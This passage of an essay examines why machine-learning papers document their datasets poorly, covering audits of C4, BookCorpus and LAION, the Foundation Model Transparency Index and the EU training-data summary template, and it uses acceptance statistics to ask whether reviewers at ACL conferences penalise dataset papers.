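Auditors can do some of this work without help from the builders. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a method that uses only the scores of many models on many benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The scores should also correlate less with scores for other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

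Checking whether benchmarks agree is useful, but they can agree because they share a flaw. Two benchmarks that took their questions from calculator-free exams, which mostly use small numbers, would agree closely, and both would overrate a model that is very bad with large numbers. To rule this out, an auditor has to know where the questions came from.

### Whether open files make descriptions unnecessary

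Outsiders have audited LAION, the public collection of image-text pairs, by searching it, without needing its builders to tell them what it contained. Someone could argue from this that descriptions matter only when the data is secret, and that researchers should publish their files and stop worrying about documentation.

An auditor who had to choose between a dataset's files and a page of description would usually do better with the files. Builders can describe only what they know about, and C4's builders may well not have known how much of their text came from patents. Descriptions can also be wrong. Anyone who trusted the BookCorpus paper would have believed that the dataset contained 11,038 different books, and only an examination of the files showed otherwise.

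A dataset's files contain only what its builders kept, so an auditor can search LAION for offensive pictures but not for pictures that a filter removed. The most serious finding about C4 concerned pages that had been filtered out, and Dodge and colleagues recommend that anyone who filters a web crawl document what they exclude.

Label files don't usually include the instructions given to annotators. Kern and colleagues got different labels for the same tweets just by changing the screen layout. Someone who downloaded one of those sets of labels couldn't tell which layout had produced it, or that the layout had affected the labels.

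The files also don't show why a dataset's builders made their choices, and auditors need those reasons to decide what counts as a fault. C4's builders said they wanted to remove offensive language, so Dodge and colleagues could call the loss of medical and legal pages a side effect. If the builders had been making a dataset for small children, some of the same removals might have been deliberate.

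An auditor can sometimes guess the reason for a design decision, but the guess may differ from the reason the paper gives. The BookCorpus paper explains the 20,000-word minimum as a way to avoid short stories, which might be "noisier". Bandy and Vincent think the number probably came from Smashwords, which has a button for showing only books over 20,000 words. Both explanations could be true, since the builders may have wanted long books and used the available button.

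A dataset's files can also disappear. The BookCorpus website now directs visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords, where the catalogue has changed. A good description of the original files would have let people judge how closely their own version matched them.

### Data that companies do not release

Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading language models, so they depend on what the companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclosed about their main model. The average score was 41.

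Twenty of the points concern data: twelve for how the company acquired it, three for how the company processed it, and five for properties such as its size and mix of languages. The companies averaged 31% on acquisition and 15% on properties, the lowest score for any topic. Eight of the 13 companies got no points for properties. IBM got full marks on both topics, and without it the averages would fall to 25% and 8%.

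The index covers design decisions. A company can earn points for publishing the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data, and for explaining each processing method, its purpose and how the company carried it out. It can earn another point for describing the data well enough for an outsider to replicate it. IBM earned that point. Writer may have too, but no other company did, because the other three that scored any points for data properties earned them for disclosing the size of the data.

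Wan and colleagues' chart of scores by topic leaves out data processing, but their other figures imply that Anthropic, Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on it.

The average across all 100 points fell from 58 in 2024, but this doesn't mean companies became that much more secretive. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made some others stricter and added companies they hadn't scored before. Seven companies sent in reports about themselves, half as many as the year before, and the team had to search for information about the other six.

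Companies that let anyone download their models aren't necessarily open about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open-source software. There are exceptions outside this group, such as a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code.

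The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained them on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary must cover every stage of training. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

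Most of the template is about sources. Companies must name the main public datasets they used and describe what they collected from the web, including the crawlers and the period of collection. They must also list the websites that supplied the most text, normally the top 10% by size of content. They can give much less detail about licensed data, conversations with users and text written by other models. They report the total amount of data only as one of three very broad ranges, and they don't have to give the exact mix of sources.

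One part of the template covers data processing, but only the steps that affect people's legal rights, mainly those the company took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The European Commission says it deliberately left "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office also will not check whether a company used any particular book or article.

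C4's word list is a good test of these disclosure schemes. Under the European rules, a company that had built C4 for its own model would have to tell the public that the text came from a 2019 crawl and that much of it came from Google's patent site. It probably wouldn't have to mention the word list, because swearing and medical advice aren't illegal. To earn all the processing points in the transparency index, the company would have to disclose the list and its purpose, but taking part is voluntary. Neither scheme would require it to publish the removed pages or measure whose writing they contained.

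California has a similar law on training data. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that such laws reveal what a dataset is made of but not the practices, standards and reasons behind it. The text of the European template supports this. A copyright holder may learn enough from a summary to start asking questions, which was one of its main aims, but a researcher will learn very little about why a company kept one page and deleted another.

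## Why methods papers say little about their data

Companies that train language models have an obvious motive to say little about their data, which is to protect trade secrets. Most researchers who write conference papers have no such secrets, and their omissions are usually explained by career incentives. They need papers at a few conferences, where reviewers favour new methods and record scores. Data work takes longer than work on models and earns less credit. Researchers therefore devote their pages to methods and results, and cut the details of the data.

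There is some evidence for most of this chain, but very little for its final step.

### Careers and prestige

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for tasks such as detecting cancer, assessing loans and predicting where poachers will strike. The interviewees described work on models as the way to gain prestige and advance their careers. Publications about models bring citations, which help people compete for jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data are harder to track and rarely rewarded. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India.

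These people were describing their own work, but few of them wrote conference papers as their main job. Twenty-eight worked at start-ups, 16 at large companies and only nine in academia.

In *Do We Encourage Researchers to Use Inappropriate Data Sets?*, Ehud Reiter, who works on programs that write text, describes a junior researcher who asked him for Weathergov, a collection of weather forecasts. Reiter explained that a rule-based program had written these forecasts, so a model trained on them would mostly learn to copy the program's rules. He recommended SumTime, which contains forecasts written by people. The researcher replied that it was much easier to publish at ACL and similar conferences with Weathergov, and pointed out that someone who had published a paper using Weathergov had won a Google fellowship.

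The fellowship may have had nothing to do with the dataset, and this is only one conversation. But the researcher had just heard what was wrong with Weathergov and still thought it was the better career choice.

### What influential papers emphasise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It checked each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence for qualities that the paper presented as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89%, and novelty in 77%. The novelty was usually a new method or theoretical result. Very few authors recommended their paper for applying an existing method to a new area.

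Two readers independently marked 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values each paper expressed (kappa = 0.45), but substantially on which values were most common overall.

The study is good evidence of what authors expect readers to admire, but weaker evidence of what reviewers reward, because it includes no rejected papers. If authors also boast about performance in 96% of rejected papers, boasting doesn't help them get accepted. The team also skipped the middle of each paper, where authors usually describe their data, so the study can't show how much of that description is missing.

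*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) builds on this method and lists ten common values in computer science. The list includes performance and novelty, but also a group that includes openness and reproducibility, so some authors evidently think careful sharing is worth advertising too. But *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that machine-learning researchers still treat benchmark scores as sufficient evidence, and that even the applied tracks at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML tend to rely on scores from standard datasets alone.

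### Reusing the same benchmarks

If high scores on well-known benchmarks bring credit, we would expect researchers to concentrate on a few of them. Koch, Denton and colleagues tested this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using records from Papers With Code, a website where researchers listed papers and the datasets used in them. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers from 2015 to 2020 on 133 tasks, such as face recognition.

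For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. If there are *n* datasets, *x*ᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, and *x̄* is the average number of uses, the coefficient is

$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

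If one of a task's four datasets is used 28 times and the others four times each, *G* is 0.60, the median for all tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that *G* had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, that is equivalent to the leading dataset going from about 25 of the 40 uses to 28. The estimated change was smaller in language processing, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended on the details of the statistical model.

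Koch and colleagues point out that researchers need shared benchmarks to compare their methods, and that only a few institutions can afford to build very large datasets, so concentration doesn't prove that researchers are chasing prestige. Their records came partly from volunteers and partly from automatic searches, and the website's sorting of papers into tasks may be unreliable, especially for small or new tasks.

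Many methods papers contain little about data because the researchers reused an existing dataset and can cite the paper that introduced it. But the choice of dataset still needs a reason, especially when the dataset was made for something else. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation tested their models on datasets made for that purpose. Birhane and colleagues found that authors rarely justify their choice of datasets when they claim that a method generalises.

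Reuse can't explain why authors who do build a dataset describe it badly.

### The cost of data work

Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, argues that language researchers have to produce papers in two months to stay competitive, and lack the time and training for careful data work. One of the 30 dataset builders interviewed by Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, spent two years downloading data by hand because the source didn't allow automatic collection. Few datasets take that long, but a researcher who needs several papers a year can't risk many such projects.

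Another of the 30 interviewees called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". Zhao and colleagues chose people who had tried to build fair datasets, so this group probably cared more about data than most researchers do and may have felt the lack of recognition more strongly.

A dataset can still make a researcher's career. Rogers mentions SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions that greatly influenced language research, but calls such successes "unicorn" resources. Koch and colleagues found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they recorded. Building a dataset is therefore risky for most groups, because it is expensive and the result will probably attract few users.

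Even people who publish datasets may share the field's preference for models. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) analysed papers introducing computer-vision datasets and concluded that the dataset creators valued model work at the expense of data work, and efficiency at the expense of care.

These sources agree, but they are not fully independent. Denton and Hanna also co-wrote the studies by Koch and colleagues and by Hutchinson and colleagues. Rogers cites Sambasivan and colleagues on the low status of data work.

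### What reviewers ask about

Reiter once reviewed a paper whose datasets he thought were unrepresentative. Another reviewer answered that earlier researchers had used the same datasets, so it would be unfair to reject the paper for using them.

Reviewers have some reason to accept an established dataset without examining it. Researchers who reuse a benchmark need it to compare their results with earlier ones, and a conference that has accepted ten papers using a dataset looks arbitrary if it rejects the eleventh for using it. But if every reviewer thinks this way, some datasets will never be properly examined. When a dataset first appears in a methods paper, the reviewers may concentrate on the method, and later reviewers then assume that somebody has already checked the data.

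Researchers make the same assumption when they choose datasets. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had built widely cited datasets. A creator of TweetEval, a benchmark for classifying tweets, told them that the team hadn't checked for certain biases because most of the datasets it used had already been published.

Authors may also fear that describing their data honestly will hurt their paper in review. Zamir, who worked on the image dataset Taskonomy, told Orr and Crawford that reviewers are more likely to reject a paper when its authors admit limitations, because reviewers can simply copy those limitations into their reviews. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar problem with annotator agreement. Dataset builders may want annotators to disagree on a subjective question, such as whether a joke is offensive, but reviewers may take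 low agreement as a sign of poor data.

If this fear is common, it is a separate problem from page limits, the usual explanation. More pages wouldn't persuade authors to publish something they expect reviewers to use against them.

### Whether authors cut the details

The last step in this explanation is that authors know the details of their datasets but leave them out to make room for something else. None of these studies found a case of this. Birhane and colleagues write that limited space forces researchers to make "hard choices about what to emphasize", but they offer this as a reason for studying conference papers and don't test it.

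Geiger and colleagues found that journal articles described annotation more fully than conference papers did. A shortage of space in conference papers could explain the difference, but the study's sample included very few of them.

Many of the missing details are so short that cutting them makes almost no room for another experiment. For example, many of the Twitter papers that Geiger and colleagues read don't give the number of annotators, though a sentence like "Three students labelled the tweets" is only five words.

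People also keep poor records when they aren't writing for reviewers. Sambasivan and colleagues asked 53 interviewees about "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes a series of worse problems later. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one, and 20.8% described one caused by poor documentation between organisations. An American robotics team lost four months of medical data because it lacked notes on the data and collaborators had changed the format. By contrast, a team studying marine life kept field notes detailed enough to include the time of a lunch break, which helped it trace a fault and save much of the dataset.

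Most of these people worked for companies and needed good notes for their work. They may have been in a hurry or had managers who undervalued data, but NeurIPS page limits don't explain their poor notes.

### Authors who do not know which details matter

An author may leave out the number of annotators because they didn't realise readers would want it. According to Sambasivan and colleagues, computer-science courses mostly use small, clean datasets prepared by somebody else, and don't teach students how to document data, train annotators or design a labelling task. An American academic told them that computer scientists "are never trained" in data collection. Zhao and colleagues found that even people who had set out to build fair datasets knew little of the published guidance, perhaps because much of it had appeared outside the main machine-learning conferences.

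Some researchers also have a principled reason to think the details unimportant. Rogers describes the hope that deep learning programs would find the patterns in huge amounts of data, so researchers could stop defining everything by hand. An anonymous reviewer of her paper argued that training sets are now so large that they are no longer samples but "the entire data universe". Someone who believes this won't see much point in explaining how they chose the data. Rogers replies that no collection contains everything people have said or written, so its makers have always selected something, even if they just took whatever was easiest to get.

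The team that built C4 made a choice when it used someone else's list of "bad" words unchanged, although one of its members told Orr and Crawford that editing the list would have meant imposing the team's own beliefs about what was bad.

If ignorance is the main cause, authors should report what they are asked for and omit much of the rest. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared data journals with the NeurIPS dataset track and found that each group did well on the topics its own guidelines covered. That fits ignorance, but it also fits the career explanation, since authors may answer an editor's questions only because they want to be published. A conference could test between the two by sending all its authors the same questions but telling only half of them that reviewers would score the answers. If the unscored answers were just as good, ignorance would be the better explanation.

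### Companies and their lawyers

Secrecy clearly matters for large language models, and even the European Commission's template for summaries of training data allows some. Companies also write many of the papers that other researchers rely on. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

Legal caution can block a dataset's release without blocking its description. A former Google employee told Orr and Crawford that the company's lawyers wouldn't let the C4 team publish the dataset but allowed instructions for creating it. One concern was that Google would appear to be judging some web pages better than others.

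Authors may not know the missing details if they hired a company to label the data. Zhao and colleagues report that such companies may refuse to reveal who the annotators are. One interviewee believed that the annotators' pay was fair for their countries but couldn't get the exact figures, which were confidential.

If secrecy is the main cause, the gaps should be worst in papers from companies, and should mostly concern valuable or legally risky information, such as sources and filters. OpenAI's description of CLIP fits this pattern, since it doesn't name the source of the image-text pairs. Secrecy is a poor explanation when a university group doesn't report how many students labelled its tweets. Secrecy also varies by company, as IBM's high scores for disclosure show.

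### Decisions nobody wrote down

Papers may omit some details because nobody could fully put them into words. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 machine-learning experts for *The Grind for Good Data* and concluded that processing data requires intuition and tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to explain it fully. Someone who has looked at thousands of photographs may recognise a bad one immediately but struggle to write a rule for identifying bad ones.

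Builders also improvise. One of the creators of IKEA Assembly, a dataset of people putting furniture together, told Orr and Crawford that the team had wanted equal numbers of men and women. The team recorded too many men but kept all the recordings because time and money were short. In a project that Zhao and colleagues describe, the builders left decisions about the Spanish wording to their translators. Builders could record choices like these only if they noticed at the time that they were making them.

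Google built the C4 dataset to train a language model called T5. One of the nine people on the team told Orr and Crawford that "none of us was the dataset person".

If builders never recorded their decisions, asking them later should often fail. It did for some of the steps behind MNIST, even with Bottou's help. But the C4 builder could still explain the word list in 2022. The builder said the team mainly wanted to do well on standard benchmarks, which rarely mention sex, so removing pages about it probably wouldn't hurt the model. An explanation given years later may be tidier than the original reasoning, but this one is unflattering to the team. The same person called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" as a way to remove pornography.

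Picking items by hand probably also leaves a worse record than an automated step does, because a script is itself a record. The reasons for a choice are probably missing more often than the procedure, since a script usually doesn't include them.

The remedy depends on whether authors forgot to report something or never recorded it. If they know how many annotators they hired, asking them at submission is enough. But they can't record at that point why they rejected a photograph six months earlier. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) advises dataset builders to read all its questions before collecting any data, then answer each one at the relevant stage.

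### Comparing the explanations

Papers about datasets, and the appendices that come with them, provide a rough test.

| Possible main cause | What one would expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pages | Authors put the details in appendices | Gaps remain even where appendices are free |
| No credit for datasets | Authors describe the data fully when the dataset is the contribution | Papers in the NeurIPS dataset track still have gaps |
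| Authors don't know what matters | They report what guidelines ask for and omit much of the rest | Mostly fits, but incentives could have the same effect |
| Secrecy | Gaps are worst for companies' sources and filters | Fits CLIP and many language models, but not small academic projects |
| Nobody kept a record | Builders can't answer later, especially about reasons | Fits parts of MNIST, but not C4's word list |

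Page limits alone are a poor explanation for missing details about data. Papers in the dataset track have appendices that don't count toward the limit and no new algorithm to describe, yet they still leave details out.

The explanation is quite believable if the constraint is effort rather than space. An appendix gives authors room to describe their data but no reason to do it, since reviewers don't have to read it, and a team with two months per paper may prefer to start the next one. This also explains why the dataset track didn't solve the problem, because a conference can reward people for releasing a large, useful dataset without rewarding them for describing it well.

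But the incentive theory could be used to explain any omission. If a methods paper omits a detail, one can blame the reward for methods, and if a dataset paper omits it, one can blame the reward for size or usefulness. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to predict that authors will report more when documentation affects their chances of acceptance, but not much more when they receive only extra pages or a list of questions.

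The dataset track is also an imperfect comparison, because its authors might have described their data even less fully in a methods paper. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same questions to methods papers and dataset papers, ideally by the same authors.

Different details probably go missing for different reasons. Papers probably omit small facts about labelling, such as the number of annotators, because authors don't think of them and reviewers don't ask. Secrecy explains many of the gaps in companies' descriptions of their training data. The reasons for design decisions are often missing because nobody wrote them down. The low status of data work makes most of these problems worse, because it affects what universities teach, what reviewers check and whether a team appoints anyone to keep notes. Incentives are therefore probably an important background cause, but the evidence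 doesn't support the more specific claim that authors have a full account of their data and cut it to fit the page limit.

Researchers could improve on this guess fairly cheaply by choosing a few hundred recent methods papers that introduced a dataset, listing what each left out, and emailing the authors to ask for it. Authors who had only cut the details could send them the same day. Others would have to refuse or admit that they didn't know. The share of authors in each group would show how much of the problem better incentives at submission could solve.

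## How reviewers judge papers whose contribution is a dataset

A conference may publish few dataset papers because researchers submit few or because reviewers score them low. Its rules may also put these papers at a disadvantage even when reviewers are fair, for instance by leaving no time to open the data. Hutchinson and colleagues' assertion was about papers failing in review, so a shortage of submissions would not support it.

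Nearly all the evidence comes from language research, where conference organisers have published unusually detailed figures about their own decisions.

### What researchers report about reviewers

According to Heinzerling's 2019 essay in The Gradient, the one source Hutchinson and colleagues cited, reviewers at ACL conferences lean by default towards accepting a paper whose new model beats the state of the art. But a dataset paper has to overcome the feeling that it "only introduces a new dataset" and that people who make datasets aren't doing real science.

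Heinzerling also points out that someone improving a model can watch the score go up from day to day, whereas the reward for a dataset comes much later, if at all. That delay would keep dataset submissions down even if every reviewer were fair. He accepts that selective conferences can't publish every dataset paper. But if a field has to have too many models or too many datasets, he would choose too many datasets, because they do more lasting good.

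Rogers and Augenstein (2020) offer an explanation for the attitude in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, a paper about natural language processing. A conference effectively asks its reviewers to rank all submissions and find the top quarter, but the papers near the cut-off are so different in kind that there is no right order. At SIGCOMM 2006, a computer-networking conference, the organisers gave the disputed papers up to nine extra reviewers, who had to weigh an incomplete evaluation in one paper against narrow applicability in another and were reportedly "nearly driven insane".

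Most reviewers are unpaid, and Rogers and Augenstein argue that they cope by using shortcuts. They check whether the paper beats the state of the art, whether the topic is fashionable, and whether the method looks sophisticated. A paper that offers only a dataset has no method, so it does badly on at least two of these checks before reviewers consider the data.

According to Rogers and Augenstein, reviewers routinely reject resource papers (the usual name for dataset papers in language research) simply for being resource papers. They add that reviewers may also penalize a paper if its data isn't in English, if the dataset isn't the largest of its kind, or if the paper includes linguistic detail at the expense of deep-learning experiments. An author who expects the last penalty has a reason to replace a page about the data with another experiment, even in a dataset paper.

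Rogers and Augenstein give no count to support the word "routinely", but there is at least one concrete example. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared service that reviews papers for the ACL conferences, tells its reviewers about a colleague who criticised a paper for mostly describing a corpus (a collection of texts) and how it was collected, and who concluded that the paper "contains little scientific contribution". ARR doesn't say when or at which conference this happened, so the example shows only that some reviewers have thought this way.

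These witnesses are not entirely separate, since Rogers and Augenstein also wrote the 2021 version of ARR's guidelines.

### Dismissive comments in real reviews

If reviewers routinely dismiss dataset papers, some reviews should show it. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 684 ARR reviews from 2022, covering 476 papers, for "lazy thinking", the ACL community's term for dismissing a paper on superficial grounds. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 suspicious passages from the reviewers' lists of weaknesses, and people with reviewing experience sorted 500 of these into 18 classes. Sixteen of the classes are kinds of lazy thinking, including one for marking a paper down because it is a resource paper.

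The most common kind of criticism was a demand for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints that the work wasn't novel enough and then complaints about the authors' English. The resource class was not among the top three. Purkayastha and colleagues show its frequency only as a bar in a chart, without giving a number.

This counts a little against the idea that reviewers often write "it's only a dataset", but the study could easily have missed such comments. GPT-4 selected the passages using ARR's list of common faults, which had no entry for resource papers. Purkayastha and colleagues added that class afterwards, from the guidelines of an earlier conference, EMNLP 2020 (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing). So a passage that dismissed a dataset paper would have reached the annotators mainly if it also resembled another fault.

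The class would also be small if few of the 476 papers were dataset papers, even if reviewers treated those few badly. A reviewer who dislikes datasets may instead write that the work lacks novelty, a criticism that belongs to a different class. The annotators found the classes hard to tell apart. In the last round of practice, two of them reached a kappa of 0.52, and a new group who labelled the same passages reached 0.48.

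The available reviews may also over-represent careful reviewing. ARR releases reviews for research only if the reviewers and authors consent, and someone who wrote a careless review is perhaps less likely to agree.

### Rules that suit other kinds of paper

Even reviewers who like datasets have to assess them under rules designed for methods. Rogers and Augenstein note that reviewers have only a few hours for each paper. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to report any undisclosed problem they find in a resource paper's data but does not require them to look at the data, so they can recommend a dataset without opening it.

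The main evidence for a dataset is in its files, whereas the main evidence for a new method is usually a table of scores in the paper. A reviewer who doesn't open the files has to rely on the paper's description of the dataset or on something easy to compare, such as size.

Anonymous review makes datasets harder to share with reviewers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) can reject a submission without review if it links to a repository that reveals the authors, and it forbids links to services such as Dropbox that may record who opened the link. Researchers can usually remove their names from a few files of code, but it is probably harder to disguise a collection of scans from one hospital or a corpus that already has a website. Authors can send an anonymous sample instead, but reviewers who see only a sample can miss faults in the full dataset. A reviewer with 20 books from BookCorpus would have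 been unlikely to notice that thousands of the files were duplicates.

ARR limits long papers to eight pages and short papers to four, excluding the ethics and limitations sections. Like NeurIPS, it lets reviewers ignore the appendices. It also asks that the main paper include any detail important for understanding the work, so the builder of a complicated dataset faces awkward choices about what to include.

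Criteria that reward novelty can be a poor fit for dataset papers, since a carefully made dataset may contain no new idea. ACL Rolling Review now tells reviewers that a high-quality resource for a language or subject that has none may be a significant contribution, even if it doesn't sound novel or exciting. It also warns them not to demand state-of-the-art results from papers that don't claim them.

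ARR also tells reviewers not to simply copy a paper's stated limitations into a list of weaknesses, a practice Zamir complained about elsewhere. It allows them to challenge a choice that follows a bad precedent, as Reiter tried to do.

It is unclear how many reviewers follow such advice. When the organisers of ACL 2023 asked their reviewers about training materials, 13.4% of respondents said they would probably never have time for them in any format.

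### Papers with new data in 2020 and 2021

The first large measurement came from a checklist. From 2020, authors submitting to several language conferences had to state whether their papers included details such as the number of parameters in each model. One item was a complete description of how they had collected any new data, including the instructions to annotators and quality control methods. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

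*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, ACL 2021 and NAACL 2021, excluding papers that were withdrawn or rejected without review. On the item about describing new data, authors answered "yes" for 38.2% of submissions and "no" for 6.3%. Since authors without new data should have chosen "not applicable", this implies that 44.5% of submissions contained new data.

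Submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest. The overall rate was 39.4%, which implies rates of about 36.6% with new data and 41.7% without. Across the four conferences, the difference is roughly 240 papers. Both rates include acceptances to *Findings*, a second-tier publication that three of the four conferences offered for sound papers that missed the main programme.

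Poor reporting doesn't seem to explain the gap. Papers whose authors claimed to have fully described their data collection were still accepted at a below-average rate. For most other items, papers with a "yes" were accepted at an above-average rate. Most authors with new data also claimed to have reported its basic statistics (97.3%), how they split it into training and test sets (91.7%) and how they processed it (91.4%).

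Magnusson and colleagues suspect two causes. New datasets may be harder for other people to reproduce, and reviewers may value modelling above data collection. The checklist can't separate these causes or rule out a third, that the papers with new data were weaker on average. A team that has spent four months on annotation may have only a few weeks left for experiments and writing, and even unprejudiced reviewers would then give its paper a lower score.

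For comparison, *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) found that papers submitted to ICLR at least a week before the deadline had an acceptance rate of about 44.0%, against 38.9% overall, which is also a difference of 5.1 points. Presumably the early papers were better prepared and reviewers did not favour them for being early, so differences in preparation can easily produce a gap of this size.

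Some authors also seem to have answered "yes" to every item just to get through the form. The acceptance rate for the 664 submissions with "yes" throughout was about seven percentage points below average. All of them count as having new data, whether or not they did, so they may explain part of the gap, but excluding them would still leave a difference of more than four points.

A paper with new data is not necessarily a dataset paper. If a team labels 500 sentences to test its new parser, reviewers will judge the parser. Magnusson and colleagues' data didn't include the papers' titles or types of contribution, so they couldn't count the dataset papers. Two years later, about 19% of the papers that ACL reviewed declared a data resource as one of their contributions. If the share was similar in 2020 and 2021, more than half of the papers with new data were not dataset papers.

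These figures can still suggest how badly dataset papers might have fared. If 19% of submissions were dataset papers, and other papers with new data did as well as papers without any, then dataset papers would have had an acceptance rate of about 30%, compared with 42% for papers without new data. That would be a serious penalty, but it would not make acceptance rare.

The result may not apply outside language research either. Magnusson and colleagues compared their figures with those from a similar checklist at NeurIPS 2019. For nearly every item about experimental results on that checklist, papers that answered "yes" had a below-average acceptance rate. So a low acceptance rate for NeurIPS papers with new data would not have shown that reviewers disliked data in particular.

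### What reviewers accepted without a description

The same checklist covers methods papers that introduce a dataset along the way, a group most studies of documentation have missed. Of the submissions with new data, 14.1% (about 650 papers) did not fully describe how the data were collected, according to their authors. 28.9% did not link to the data.

These figures are probably too low, because authors were grading themselves and may have thought a description complete when an outsider would not. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to have made their code available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when a reviewer checked. But some authors chose "no" for the description when they had no new data to describe, which would make the 14.1% too high.

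Nearly one in eleven of the papers with new data neither shared it nor described its collection. A reviewer of such a paper has almost nothing to go on as far as the data is concerned. Yet 28.9% of these papers were successful. (By coincidence, this is the same percentage as for missing links.)

That is about eight points below the rate for all papers with new data, so leaving out the documentation does seem to go with a lower chance of acceptance. But the penalty is mild, if it is a penalty at all, since careless teams may write worse papers in other ways too. An author who finds documentation tedious could reasonably conclude that reviewers will forgive its absence, particularly if the paper's main claim is about a model. This supports the view that authors leave details out because nobody insists on them.

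### Acceptance rates at ACL 2023

The organisers of ACL 2023 asked authors what their papers contributed. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives the results, along with acceptance rates for each of the conference's 26 subject tracks.

In the "Resources and Evaluation" track, 28.17% of the 213 direct submissions (those that did not come through ARR) reached the main conference. The track on large language models had the same rate, and only the track on the sounds and structure of words had a higher one, at six papers out of 21.

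The report's overall acceptance rate for direct submissions, 20.73%, makes the dataset track look very successful, but it covers more papers than the track rates do. It is based on 4,559 submissions, while the tracks add up to 3,693, and 22 of the 26 tracks have rates above it. The extra papers probably include many that authors withdrew or organisers rejected without review. Of the papers listed by track, the main conference accepted about 23.8%.

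At that rate, Resources and Evaluation would have had about 51 papers in the main conference instead of 60. The nine extra papers could easily be due to chance, but the track did no worse than average. Its share of papers in *Findings* was slightly below average, so there is no sign that the organisers were diverting dataset papers to the second tier.

The track also contained papers on evaluation methods, and many datasets were in other tracks, so the figures by type of contribution are more useful. Authors could declare several types for one paper, and the rates below include *Findings*.

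| Declared contribution | Share of papers | Acceptance rate with it | Acceptance rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 61.5% | 46.66% | 47.33% |
| Data resource | 19% | 49.25% | 46.37% |
| Software or trained models | 12.14% | 56.75% | 45.56% |
| Theory | 3.8% | 56.85% | 46.53% |
| Reproduction of earlier work | 2.08% | 66.25% | 46.51% |
| Survey | 1.64% | 44.44% | 46.96% |

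Papers with a data resource did slightly better than papers without one and papers reporting engineering experiments, which reviewers supposedly like most. But when Rogers and colleagues controlled for other features of the papers, such as length, the effect of a data resource was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

The percentages imply that 731 papers declared a data resource, and that only 155 of them were in the Resources and Evaluation track. The acceptance rate was 48.39% for those papers and 49.48% for the 576 in other tracks, where reviewers might be expected to have less sympathy for datasets.

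Authors could declare several contributions, so many of the 576 papers probably also offered a model or an analysis. Hutchinson and colleagues were discussing papers solely about datasets. The closest match is the 155 papers in the track, of which 75 were accepted.

Even so, few papers in the proceedings came from that track. Its direct submissions made up 60 of the about 880 main-conference papers in the 26 tracks, or 7%. The track had received only 6% of the submissions, so its share was small because authors submitted few papers to it, not because reviewers rejected them.

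### Whether the reviewers had changed

ACL 2023 is a poor guide to what reviewers did in 2019, because its organisers tried to prevent this kind of bias. They asked reviewers which types of contribution they were willing to review, and matched 85% of reviews on that basis. They also circulated a list of 14 bad reasons to reject a paper, expanded from a list of eight from EMNLP 2020, and told area chairs when a reviewer had not declared an interest in a paper's type of contribution.

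Authors could also complain about reviews, and they flagged 152 of the 12,606 (1.21%) for not matching the type of contribution. Even if all 152 were reviews of data-resource papers, they would make up only about 7% of the reviews those papers received. Authors flagged a further 5.38% of reviews for lazy objections such as "not novel" or "not SOTA", and some of those may also have involved datasets.

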